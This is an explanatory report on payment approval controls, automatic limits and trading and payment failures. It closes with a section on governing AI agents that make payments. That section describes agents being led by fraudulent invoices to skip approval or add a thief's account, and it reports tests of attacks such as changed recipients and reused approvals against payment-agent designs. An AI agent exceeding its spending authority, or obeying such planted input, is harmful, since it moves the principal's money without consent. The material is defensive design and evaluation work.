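The launch seems to have gone fairly smoothly. According to the European Payments Council's *Status Update on SCT Inst Scheme, QR-Code Standardisation and VOP Scheme* (2025), after new scheme rules took effect on 5 October, banks in a few countries reported small, brief increases in payments rejected for taking too long. Earlier that year, some clearing systems had been delivering confirmations late, and a few reported that some confirmations never arrived. The ECB (2025) reports that at a meeting of the Euro Retail Payments Board, which brings together banks and their customers, some members described better experiences than others.

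Instant payments made up 19.7% of euro credit transfers in the third quarter of 2024, 30.7% a year later and 35.6% in the first quarter of 2026. Transactions in the ECB's own instant payment system grew from 1.35 billion in 2024 to 2.47 billion in 2025, and the ECB (2026) attributes much of that growth to the regulation. Instant payments' share was already rising before the regulation, so some of the increase would probably have happened without it.

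### Screening customers instead of payments

Sanctions checks were a major obstacle to instant payments. Many banks checked the payer and recipient of each payment against the EU's lists of people whose assets it has frozen, and an employee then had to investigate any possible match.

Banks told the European Commission that this screening flagged between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments and that 99.8% of the alerts were false, according to the Commission's 2022 impact assessment. At the top of that range, 10,000 payments would produce 940 alerts, about two of them genuine. Since nobody could investigate an alert in ten seconds, banks had to reject flagged payments or send them as ordinary transfers.

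The EU moved the check from the payment to the customer record. Each bank must now compare its customers with the sanctions lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists. During an instant payment, the two banks may not screen the payer and recipient against those lists again, because each has already checked its own customer.

Each bank therefore depends on the other having done its daily check. To discourage neglect, EU countries must be able to fine a bank at least 10% of its annual turnover. The ban on screening individual payments covers only asset freezes and similar EU measures, so a bank can still screen an instant payment for other kinds of sanctions or to comply with money-laundering law.

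This removed a manual review without requiring software to copy the reviewer's judgement. The bank can investigate a possible match before any payment depends on it, and it doesn't have to clear the same customer again for every transfer.

Each year, banks must report the share of payments they reject because of these sanctions. In April 2026 the European Banking Authority standardised how national regulators pass the data on, according to Cyprus Mail's *EBA harmonises reporting for euro payments across the European Union* (2026). The Commission has until October 2028 to report on whether the change has prevented needless rejections.

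### Checking the payee's name

Before the regulation, EU law did not require a bank to check the payee's name. The bank could send money to any valid account number, whoever owned the account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a free check called verification of payee for both ordinary and instant transfers.

Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes how the service works. The payer enters a name and account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. Before authorising the payment, the payer sees one of four results: "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". For a close match, the payer also sees the account holder's real name.

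The Dublin hotel would therefore get a warning if someone had replaced the laundry's account number with their own. Like a call-back to a known number, the check uses a record that the fraudster cannot change by sending an invoice. But if the bank shows the result only to the clerk, the manager approves the payment without seeing it.

A fraudster may get past the check by opening an account in a similar name or by telling the hotel that the laundry has changed its name. Before the regulation passed, the German Banking Industry Committee (2023), which represents the country's banks, objected that name matching would do little to prevent fraud and could itself be abused.

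The bank must let the payer go ahead despite a warning. If the money reaches the wrong account, the bank is not liable unless it failed to do the check properly and that failure caused the error, in which case it must refund the payer. As with dual control under America's Article 4A, offering the safeguard helps protect the bank from liability even when the customer ignores it.

Early results include many mismatches. ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* reports that 60% of checks in Luxembourg gave a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while 7% could not be completed. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports that 80% of 180 million checks in France in the first month gave a full or partial match, and that the warnings had little effect on the number of transfers.

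Most "no match" results must be false alarms. At Luxembourg's rate, 1,000 payments would produce 140 "no match" warnings. If one of those payments is going to the wrong account and the check catches it, the other 139 warnings are false alarms. Banks use different matching methods, so a German company may fail the check because the payer wrote "GmbH" instead of spelling out its legal form. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* warns that frequent mismatches can lead customers to ignore later warnings.

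The public's own reports are more encouraging. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million checks in the first five months, according to its *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*. In a February 2026 survey, 68% of the population had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. That is about a third of the population, which seems far too many for fraud alone. Some people had probably caught typing errors, and others may have counted harmless spelling differences.

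The United States has not gone as far. In January 2026, the Federal Reserve introduced a tool for checking payees' names to help banks reduce fraud and misdirected payments, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026).

### Companies that skip the payee check

EU businesses may opt out of payee verification when they send payments in a batch, and most seem to do so. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee go-live* (2026) reports the share of payment files that companies sent through one system without requesting the check.

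| Type of transfer | October 2025 | November 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| Instant | 81% | 69% | 70% | 67% |

These are shares of files, not of payments, and they come from one bank. Still, they suggest that the check often doesn't happen for supplier payments.

Companies have practical reasons for opting out. Most treasury software has no step for the results yet. Under the German system, a company had to approve or reject the whole file after seeing them, so one mismatch could hold up hundreds of good payments. Deutsche Bank describes a newer method that sends the matching payments automatically and returns only the others for another approval. The company then needs staff to work through its own queue of exceptions.

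The payment company Convera handles mismatches more leniently. According to its *Verification of Payee (VoP)*, since 15 June 2026 the company has automatically sent payments in uploaded files if the result is a match, a close match or "verification not possible". This keeps the queue short, but it treats a check that could not be done as if it had been passed.

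## Which automatic limits and after-the-fact checks replaced the approver?

When banks stopped having someone read every transaction, they replaced that person with several narrower controls. Some block transactions that are too large or look like fraud, while others find losses afterwards or determine who pays for them. People now set limits, respond to alerts and recover money. As with dual control, most of the public evidence on how well these controls work comes from failures.

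### Controls before and after a loss

A hard block stops a transaction and cannot be overridden by the user, while a soft block is a warning the user can dismiss. If the hotel's clerk typed £184,000 instead of £18,400, a hard block at £50,000 would stop the payment. With a soft block, the clerk could dismiss the warning and continue.

An exposure limit caps a running total, such as everything a trader has bought that day, so it can catch small mistakes that add up. A kill switch shuts down a whole system at once. Fraud-scoring software estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent from details such as the amount, the device and whether the payee is new. The score helps only if the bank acts on it, which Patco's bank failed to do.

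| Control | When it acts | What it does about a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Before the transaction leaves | Prevents it, if the transaction breaks the limit |
| Soft block | Before the transaction leaves | Prevents it only if the user takes notice |
| Fraud score | Usually before | Picks out payments to refuse or hold |
| Hold | Before the money leaves | Gives someone time to investigate |
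| Exposure limit | While a total builds up | Caps the loss |
| Kill switch | After something has gone wrong | Stops the loss from growing |
| Reconciliation | Usually after | Finds the loss, so that someone can try to recover the money |
| Reimbursement | After | Moves the loss from the victim to someone else |

### Citi's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a single order at Citigroup's London trading business ran into most of these controls within 15 minutes. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) focuses on that day, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers the four years before it.

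A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk this created for Citi, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a "basket", a group of orders placed together. A tool for working out the basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order straight into the order system.

The system had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created 349 share orders worth $444 billion in total.

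The trader did check the size, using a field that normally showed the basket's value. That morning the field's price feed was missing, so the software used a price of −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible, and the trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screenfuls to read the rest. The basket had triggered a soft block for baskets above $100 million, but that warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because of the missing prices. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

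The pop-up let the trader either override the soft warnings or cancel everything. The trader overrode the warnings without reading them all. Hard blocks still cancelled every order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. A final box showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
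| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to a trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped $255 billion of sales before trading began. Some of that was luck, since the trading system refused the last seven orders because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday, not because of the orders' size. The chosen algorithm also helped because it was designed to spread the sales over the day, so most of the $189 billion had not yet reached the market when other controls began suspending orders.

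Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citi lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

The trader found the mistake while checking a junior colleague's work. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen, expecting a position of about $1.1 billion in shares, but the screen showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10.

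Two teams at Citi should have noticed the error sooner. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why.

The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

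A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citi's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but Citi had never introduced it in London. The FCA calls this limit the "primary preventive control" for such mistakes. Another hard block, on orders that were large compared with a share's normal daily trading, would also have cancelled the whole basket if it had covered orders sent to the algorithms.

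Citi had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the error two years later.

The Prudential Regulation Authority lists earlier problems at Citi. In 2020 Citi's auditors reported that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. In another system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in just over a year without knowing they needed approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but loosening a limit, like changing a supplier's bank details, warrants a second approver even if nobody approves individual orders.

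An automatic check can also stop working without anyone knowing. In May 2021 a software bug switched off Citi's check for duplicate orders, and the bank created more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second. The stock exchange noticed, but Citi's monitoring staff did not, because the check that should have alerted them was off.

### The Market Access Rule

American brokers must have automatic limits by law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out what their controls must be reasonably designed to do:

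- stop orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- stop orders with an obviously wrong price or size
- stop orders that appear to be duplicates
- keep the broker within the other regulations that apply to it

No person has to approve individual orders, but the broker must write these controls down and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

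### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a limit

The SEC's order concerns Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 its technicians installed new code on the router's servers, but one technician missed one of the eight servers.

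That server still held an old function, "Power Peg", which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders with that setting started the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so the function did not stop.

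Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million.

Nobody could have approved trades at that speed, but an exposure limit could have stopped them. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, and at the morning's average rate it would have passed that limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. It relied on staff to watch a screen that didn't display the limits, gave no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

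Staff saw the position growing but had no procedure for when to disconnect the router, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. One attempt removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. A kill switch would have helped only if someone had been willing to use it before understanding the problem.

Two simpler human checks might have prevented the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read such messages. According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could also have revealed the missed server. Having a second technician review that one change would have been easier than having a second trader review millions of orders.

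Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule.

### KfW and Lehman Brothers

Limits on price and size don't stop a payment that is correct in every detail but should no longer go out. On 15 September 2008, the German state-owned bank KfW automatically sent more than €300 million to the American investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt that day. The payment was KfW's side of an agreement to exchange euros for dollars, and KfW never received the $500 million it was due in return.

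DW's *Germany's "Dumbest Bank" to Press Charges Against Own Staff* (2008) puts the payment a few hours before Lehman declared itself insolvent, while The Local's *Prosecutors drop investigation of 'Germany's stupidest bankers'* (2010) puts it 14 minutes afterwards. Either way, Lehman's difficulties had been the main world news the day before, as DW's *Banking Blunder* (2008) points out.

According to a Bloomberg report in Dawn (2017), the error occurred because KfW had not updated a check on its trading partners that would otherwise have blocked the payment. On that account, the automatic control was suitable but its information was out of date.

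Someone at KfW may have considered stopping the payment. The Local's *KfW transfer to Lehman reportedly no mistake* (2008) relays a newspaper report that KfW officials had seen Lehman's troubles over the weekend and found no compelling reason to intervene. Withholding the money might have put KfW in breach of contract if Lehman had survived. Prosecutors dropped their investigation in 2010 for lack of evidence, and one of them said the insolvency had come "as a complete surprise" to the financial world, according to The Local. If the newspaper was right, KfW had people available to judge the risk that weekend, and they judged it wrongly.

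### Santander's Christmas payments

A bank's system can also mistakenly repeat a scheduled payment that was correct the first time. On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's British bank repeated about 75,000 payments from 2,000 business customers, worth £130 million. Harty (2021), in *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*, reports that a scheduling fault caused the duplicates, which came out of the bank's own reserves.

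The average payment was about £1,700, so a limit on single payments would have caught few of the duplicates. A person reading one of them would have seen a familiar payer and payee and an ordinary amount. A person or program could find the mistake only by comparing the payment with the earlier one, or the day's total with the expected total. A company can owe the same person the same amount twice, but 75,000 repeats in a day would have strongly suggested an error.

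Recovering the money was awkward because it had gone to so many people. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that one bank was reluctant to take the money back from customers who had spent it if doing so would overdraw their accounts.

In 2017, a configuration mistake made KfW's system repeat payments to four banks. FinTech Futures' *Germany’s KfW Bank in €5bn money transfer error* reports that KfW got everything back. The error was far larger than Santander's, but the money was easier to recover because KfW had only four recipients to ask, all of them banks.

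### Reconciliation at different speeds

According to a source quoted by FinTech Futures, KfW learned of its 2017 error when Germany's central bank told it that its account there was overdrawn. KfW said only that it had identified the mistake quickly. The overdrawn balance alone exposed the error, much as a routine reconciliation exposed the Revlon payment.

Reconciliation can also miss an error if it compares the wrong records. Santander's business customers could have compared their bank statements with their ledgers and found nothing wrong, because the second set of payments had not come out of their accounts. Only the bank and the employees who were paid twice had records that showed the error.

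Reconciliation can prevent most of a loss if it runs fast enough. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A program doing this continuously would have detected thousands of orders leaving for each one that entered, and could have shut the router down within seconds. An end-of-day comparison would have detected the problem only after Knight had lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

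### Britain slows some payments down again

Most British bank transfers arrive within seconds, which helps fraudsters who trick people into sending them money. The industry calls this authorised push payment fraud. Passwords and codes don't help against it, because the genuine customer makes the payment.

Since 30 October 2024, regulations have allowed a British bank to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must also tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes. The hold brings a person back into the process only for payments that look suspicious.

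A bank should hold a large payment on weaker suspicion than a small one. Suppose a hold costs £10 in staff time and inconvenience, money lost to fraud can't be recovered, and half of victims believe the bank's warning. Holding a £2,000 payment then saves more than it costs if the chance of fraud is above 1%. For a £200 payment, the chance would have to be above 10%. At the 1% threshold, 99 of every 100 held payments are legitimate, and some of those customers will be annoyed.

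That sum includes the victim's loss, which a bank might otherwise ignore. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers, very small businesses and small charities that fall for this kind of fraud on domestic transfers. When the duty began, it covered up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank could deduct up to £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Customers who were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud get nothing, although the bank cannot refuse a vulnerable customer because of negligence. The hotel is probably too large to qualify.

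Reimbursement gives both the sending and receiving banks a reason to prevent fraud, though it recovers nothing from the thief. The receiving bank is better placed to notice that one of its accounts belongs to a criminal. But each bank bears only half the loss, so a sending bank that counted only its own share would hold the £2,000 payment when the chance of fraud was above 2% rather than 1%. Customers may also take less care if they expect to get their money back.

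Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, for the first half of 2026. Authorised fraud rose by 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, while unauthorised fraud, in which a thief uses someone else's card or account, fell by 2% to £343.5 million. Holds and reimbursement have not been enough to bring losses down, though losses might have risen faster without them.

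Banks seem to be better at recognising a thief than a customer who has been deceived. BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%* reports that they stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the same six months, about 70% of the known attempts by value. A deceived customer uses their own phone and password, and may insist that the payment is genuine. Two-thirds of these authorised scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). UK Finance wants technology companies to do more, which would also reduce its members' costs.

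### When a limit or a delay does better than an approver

A limit is better than an approver when the mistake shows up in a number and the transaction goes through faster than a person can read it. A limit applies the same rule to the thousandth order as to the first. A second trader at Citi might have noticed the $196 billion in the last box, but might also have read the −58,000,000 in the same faulty field.

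Limits are also crude, because they have to allow the largest genuine transaction. The $4 billion block that Citi added in London is 69 times the $58 million order the trader meant to place. A trader who typed one extra zero and tried to sell $580 million of shares would stay under that limit and trigger only a soft block. A colleague who knew what the client had ordered could catch that mistake. A bank could therefore require a second person to approve any override of a soft block, provided the warnings are rare enough for people to read.

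A delay is useful when more information is likely to arrive. A scam victim may talk to a relative, or the bank may reach the customer by phone. Waiting one day would have saved KfW its €300 million, even if nobody had predicted Lehman's collapse. But a bank that routinely paid a day late would soon lose its trading partners.

Some questions, such as whether the laundry did the work or whether an urgent request makes sense, need a person because the payment data does not contain the answer. Software can use such facts once somebody records them, as KfW's check on its trading partners was meant to do. Until then, an approver can do better than the software only if they know the facts and have the authority to hold the payment.

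## How are approval rules being applied to AI agents that move money?

Financial regulators mostly leave each firm to decide which of an AI agent's actions need a person's approval. Payment companies are building systems in which a customer either approves each purchase or signs limits and lets the agent buy within them. As with dual control, the binding rules mainly set out who is responsible, and most of the detail about approvals is in guidance.

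### American brokers and banks

FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists risks from AI agents in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025). The first is that agents may act "without human validation and approval".

FINRA suggested that firms consider where to have a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but it did not require a person to approve each action. Its existing rules still apply, including one that requires a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. A broker that could show its supervision was reasonable could therefore let an agent act without approval.

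The next edition, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA suggests narrow access for agents, detailed logs and clear authority to shut them down. It also suggests keeping agents out of the systems that handle trading, payments and account changes. A broker that kept agents out of those systems would have no agent payments to approve. An agent could still draft a payment, but a person would have to enter it, which would bring back re-keying.

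Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that the US federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI. Banks' other duties still apply, and examiners continue to look at dual control and segregation of duties. A bank whose agent could send large wires alone would presumably face the same questions as one whose clerk could.

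### Britain, Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

Britain's FCA is relying on its existing rules. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the FCA's Mills Review of AI found the regulatory framework sound and proposed no separate AI rulebook, though the FCA planned a guide to good and poor practice for later in the year. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out the regulator's expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use agents.

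A senior manager responsible for an agent's payments has a strong reason to control them, but can choose how. They might require approval for every payment, or set a low payment limit and check a sample afterwards. Some regulators seem to prefer giving managers this choice. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop.

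The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that recommends standards for financial regulators and firms, published draft guidance on AI in June 2026 and invited comments until 22 July (FSB, 2026). The non-binding draft called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB also took into account how little people can review at scale.

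The final version came out on 15 October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes stronger recommendations on agents. Under these, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, and supervise riskier uses more intensively.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change matters for maker-checker because checkers rely on knowing which mistakes makers usually make, such as typing an extra zero. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack employees' tacit knowledge, so an agent might pay an odd invoice that a clerk would have queried.

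Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to choose checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval, for example before an action that is hard to reverse. Similar reasoning supports lower approval limits for payments that a company could not get back. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, had proposed broader guidelines on AI risk that also cover agents.

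### The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist, but not for payments. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This is stricter than ordinary maker-checker, which has one checker. The word "separately" also seems to rule out a second person who only countersigns the first person's conclusion. But both people may be comparing the same two blurred photographs, so they could make the same mistake.

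EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule also doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so a manager can unlock a banking app with their face without two colleagues confirming the match.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the actual start date depends on that amendment.

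| Text | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's report for 2026 | Suggestions, alongside binding rules on supervision | Consider where people should oversee agents |
| FINRA's report for 2027 | Suggestions | Keep agents out of payment systems |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Guidance | Nothing, because it leaves agents out |
| FCA's approach | Existing duties are binding | The firm and its senior managers remain responsible |
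| FSB's final guidance | Not binding | Set triggers for human approval |
| Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary | Choose checkpoints that need approval |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Binding once it applies | Two people confirm every identification |

Only the last of these requires people to confirm every result. The FSB and Singapore ask for approval of some actions, and the firm chooses which ones. The others are about oversight or responsibility in general.

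### How a customer authorises an agent's purchase

Online shops were built for a person to press the "buy" button. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, writes that today's systems offer little support for delegating authority to software or proving what the user wanted. If an agent presses the button, the shop can't tell whether the agent's owner asked for the purchase.

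AP2 is one attempt to set approval rules for payments by AI agents. Google launched the protocol with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current rules, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, rely on "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Mandates can be used in two ways.

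Suppose the hotel's agent is buying 300 towels for £1,800, and the manager wants to approve the order. In AP2's "direct" mode, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent chooses the towels, and the shop sends it a signed checkout listing the items and the price.
2. The agent passes the details to a separate screen, the "trusted surface". The manager reads the order there and signs two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
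3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the firm that holds the hotel's payment details. That firm verifies the mandate and gives the agent a payment credential.
4. The agent gives the shop the credential and the purchase mandate. The shop confirms that the manager approved the order it had offered, and its payment processor takes the money.
5. The shop and the processor issue receipts, which record whether they accepted the mandates.

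The agent is the maker and the manager is the checker. The manager can see what the hotel is buying, whereas the bank's approval screen showed only a payee and an amount.

Each mandate is tied to the checkout by a hash, a short code calculated from the checkout's contents. If the agent changed the order to 3,000 towels after the manager had signed, the codes would no longer match and the shop would have to reject the order.

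AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the trusted surface and every check of a mandate must run on ordinary program code, with no language model involved. This is a sensible response to the kind of attack that hit Bybit, whose three signers saw a false transaction on a web page. But if thieves tampered with the trusted surface's screen, the manager could sign a bad order that would pass every later check.

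### Signing the limits in advance

In AP2's "autonomous" mode, the user signs limits before the agent has found anything to buy. The payment company Worldline gives the example of a shopper who wants a new pair of trainers from a particular shop as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. The shopper signs once, and the agent buys the trainers without asking again.

The signed limits are called an open mandate. They can include a list of allowed shops and items, according to a help page from the payments company Eco. The open mandate also names the agent's digital key, so no other agent can use the mandate. AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the final mandates itself. The shop's and the payment firm's software then check the purchase against each relevant limit.

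Nobody checks the purchase itself in this mode. The user sets limits, much as an administrator sets payment limits in a company's banking software, and the shop and payment firm apply them. They can reject a €260 pair of trainers for exceeding the price limit, but not a €249 pair in the wrong size if the user forgot to specify the size.

Repeated purchases are another danger, because a user who signs a €250 limit probably wants only one pair. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the previous one. But this rule relies on the agent to obey it, while the rest of the protocol is designed to treat the agent as untrusted. To enforce the rule, the shop or payment firm would presumably have to track used mandates.

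AP2 defines five roles: the agent, the trusted surface, the shop, the payment processor and the firm that holds the payment details. One company may play several or all of them. The same company could then control a shopper's agent, approval screen and card details, much as a single account leader on the RBS website can raise payments and change the limits on them. The signatures would still show what happened, but duties would be less segregated.

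In a dispute, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence of what the user approved. AP2 does not define how to settle the dispute or who bears the loss, whereas Article 4A assigns the loss for American wires.

### Limits, approved payees and confirmation above a threshold

A company can set similar limits on an agent that pays invoices. The hotel might let its agent pay suppliers on an approved list, up to £5,000 per payment and £20,000 per week, and send everything else to the manager. The manager would have to approve the laundry's £18,400 invoice but not a £300 invoice from a regular florist.

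The weekly cap matters more for an agent than for a clerk. A clerk who splits a large bill into payments of £4,900 has to enter each one by hand and may get nervous. An agent that mistakenly splits the bill could send dozens of payments in a minute if the cap didn't stop it after four.

A person should approve any change to the list of approved accounts, just as they would a change to a supplier's bank details. Otherwise a fraudster could bypass the list by persuading the agent to add an account.

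An earlier version of AP2 also allowed step-up challenges, which are extra checks that either the user or the shop could start. A shop that received an unusually large order from an agent could ask the user to confirm it, even if the order was within the signed limits. The shop may recognise a strange purchase that the user did not think of in advance.

### What banks and retailers allow

Large banks already use agents widely, but in most published examples a person reviews the agents' work before money moves. Hsu and colleagues report that agents at DBS, a Singaporean bank, draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Each week, the payment company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 code changes written by agents, all after human review.

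BNY, an American bank, has 20,000 employees building agents on its internal platform and puts the agents through a release-approval process. Approving an agent once takes much less time than approving everything it does. The release approval resembles the double-check that Knight Capital needed when it installed new trading code. Like any one-off review, it can become outdated. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent's risk changes whenever someone updates its model or gives it a new tool.

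British banks have gone further than other European banks in testing agents with customers, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Some British financial firms limit what an AI model may do in their cyber defences and require human approval for riskier actions, according to an FCA review reported by Regulation Tomorrow (2026). JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that banks were "moving deliberately" on agents and that it preferred to adapt its existing risk controls. JPMorgan has an interest in avoiding new rules, but its existing controls already include approvals and limits.

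Retailers disagree about whether to let agents buy from their sites. Etsy was among AP2's first supporters. eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026 to ban automated tools that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Customers can still use agents to find items. eBay's rule comes unusually close to requiring approval of each purchase, although it is contractual and also protects eBay's control over its site.

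Software already makes more payments than people could approve by hand. x402 is a protocol that lets programs pay for online services, usually in digital dollars. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) reports that the x402 website claimed 75.41 million transactions in 30 days in August 2026. Approving them at five minutes each would take nearly 40,000 full-time employees. Some of these payments may not have come from AI agents, and many may have been tiny, in which case approval would cost far more than it could save. The public ledger records the payments but not whether the payer's organisation had authorised them.

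### Three designs that build approval into the system

Instructing an agent to ask before it pays is a weak control, because the agent may misunderstand the instruction or a fraudulent invoice may lead the agent to ignore it. Several designs published in 2026 therefore leave the final decision to a separate program.

In the design by Gong and colleagues, the agent can't make payments, only submit proposals that state the amount, recipient and purpose. An independent program checks each proposal against the company's limits, its current policy and any required approvals. If the proposal passes, the program issues a signed token that works once, for that exact payment, and soon expires. The payment system checks the token again before it sends the money. When the program can't confirm something important, it refuses the payment or passes it to an eligible person who is independent of the request.

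Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 48 invented cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. They compared it with an agent that could pay directly and with one whose checks were built into the software that ran it.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded, out of 36 | Valid requests accepted, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays directly | 36 | 8 |
| Checks in the agent's own software | 20 | 8 |
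| Separate program with single-use tokens | 0 | 8 |

The attacks included changing the recipient, using an expired authorisation and trying to use the same approval twice. The remaining four cases tested payments for services that were never delivered, and the system correctly did not mark them as complete.

The test used no live AI model, and Gong and colleagues say perfect scores are expected when a check is compulsory. The zero shows that the program follows its rules but doesn't show that the rules would stop real fraud. If a thief had already replaced the laundry's account number with their own in the list of approved payees, the program would presumably issue a valid token for the thief's account.

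Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, focuses more on sequences of actions that may each be harmless alone, such as reading a confidential file and later sending an email. The controlling program therefore records what the agent has done. It can pause the agent, refer the decision to a person, reduce the agent's powers, or alter, postpone or undo the action. Such a program could detect that two £9,200 payments were really one £18,400 payment, which a check on single payments would miss.

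Agents can also hand work to other agents. In Tallam's design, an agent can pass on only part of its own authority. If the hotel lets its main agent spend £5,000, that agent can't authorise a second one to spend £10,000. In Tallam's tests, the core of the program that makes these decisions limited authority correctly in every trial and took a few millionths of a second per decision. He has not yet tested the whole system with working agents.

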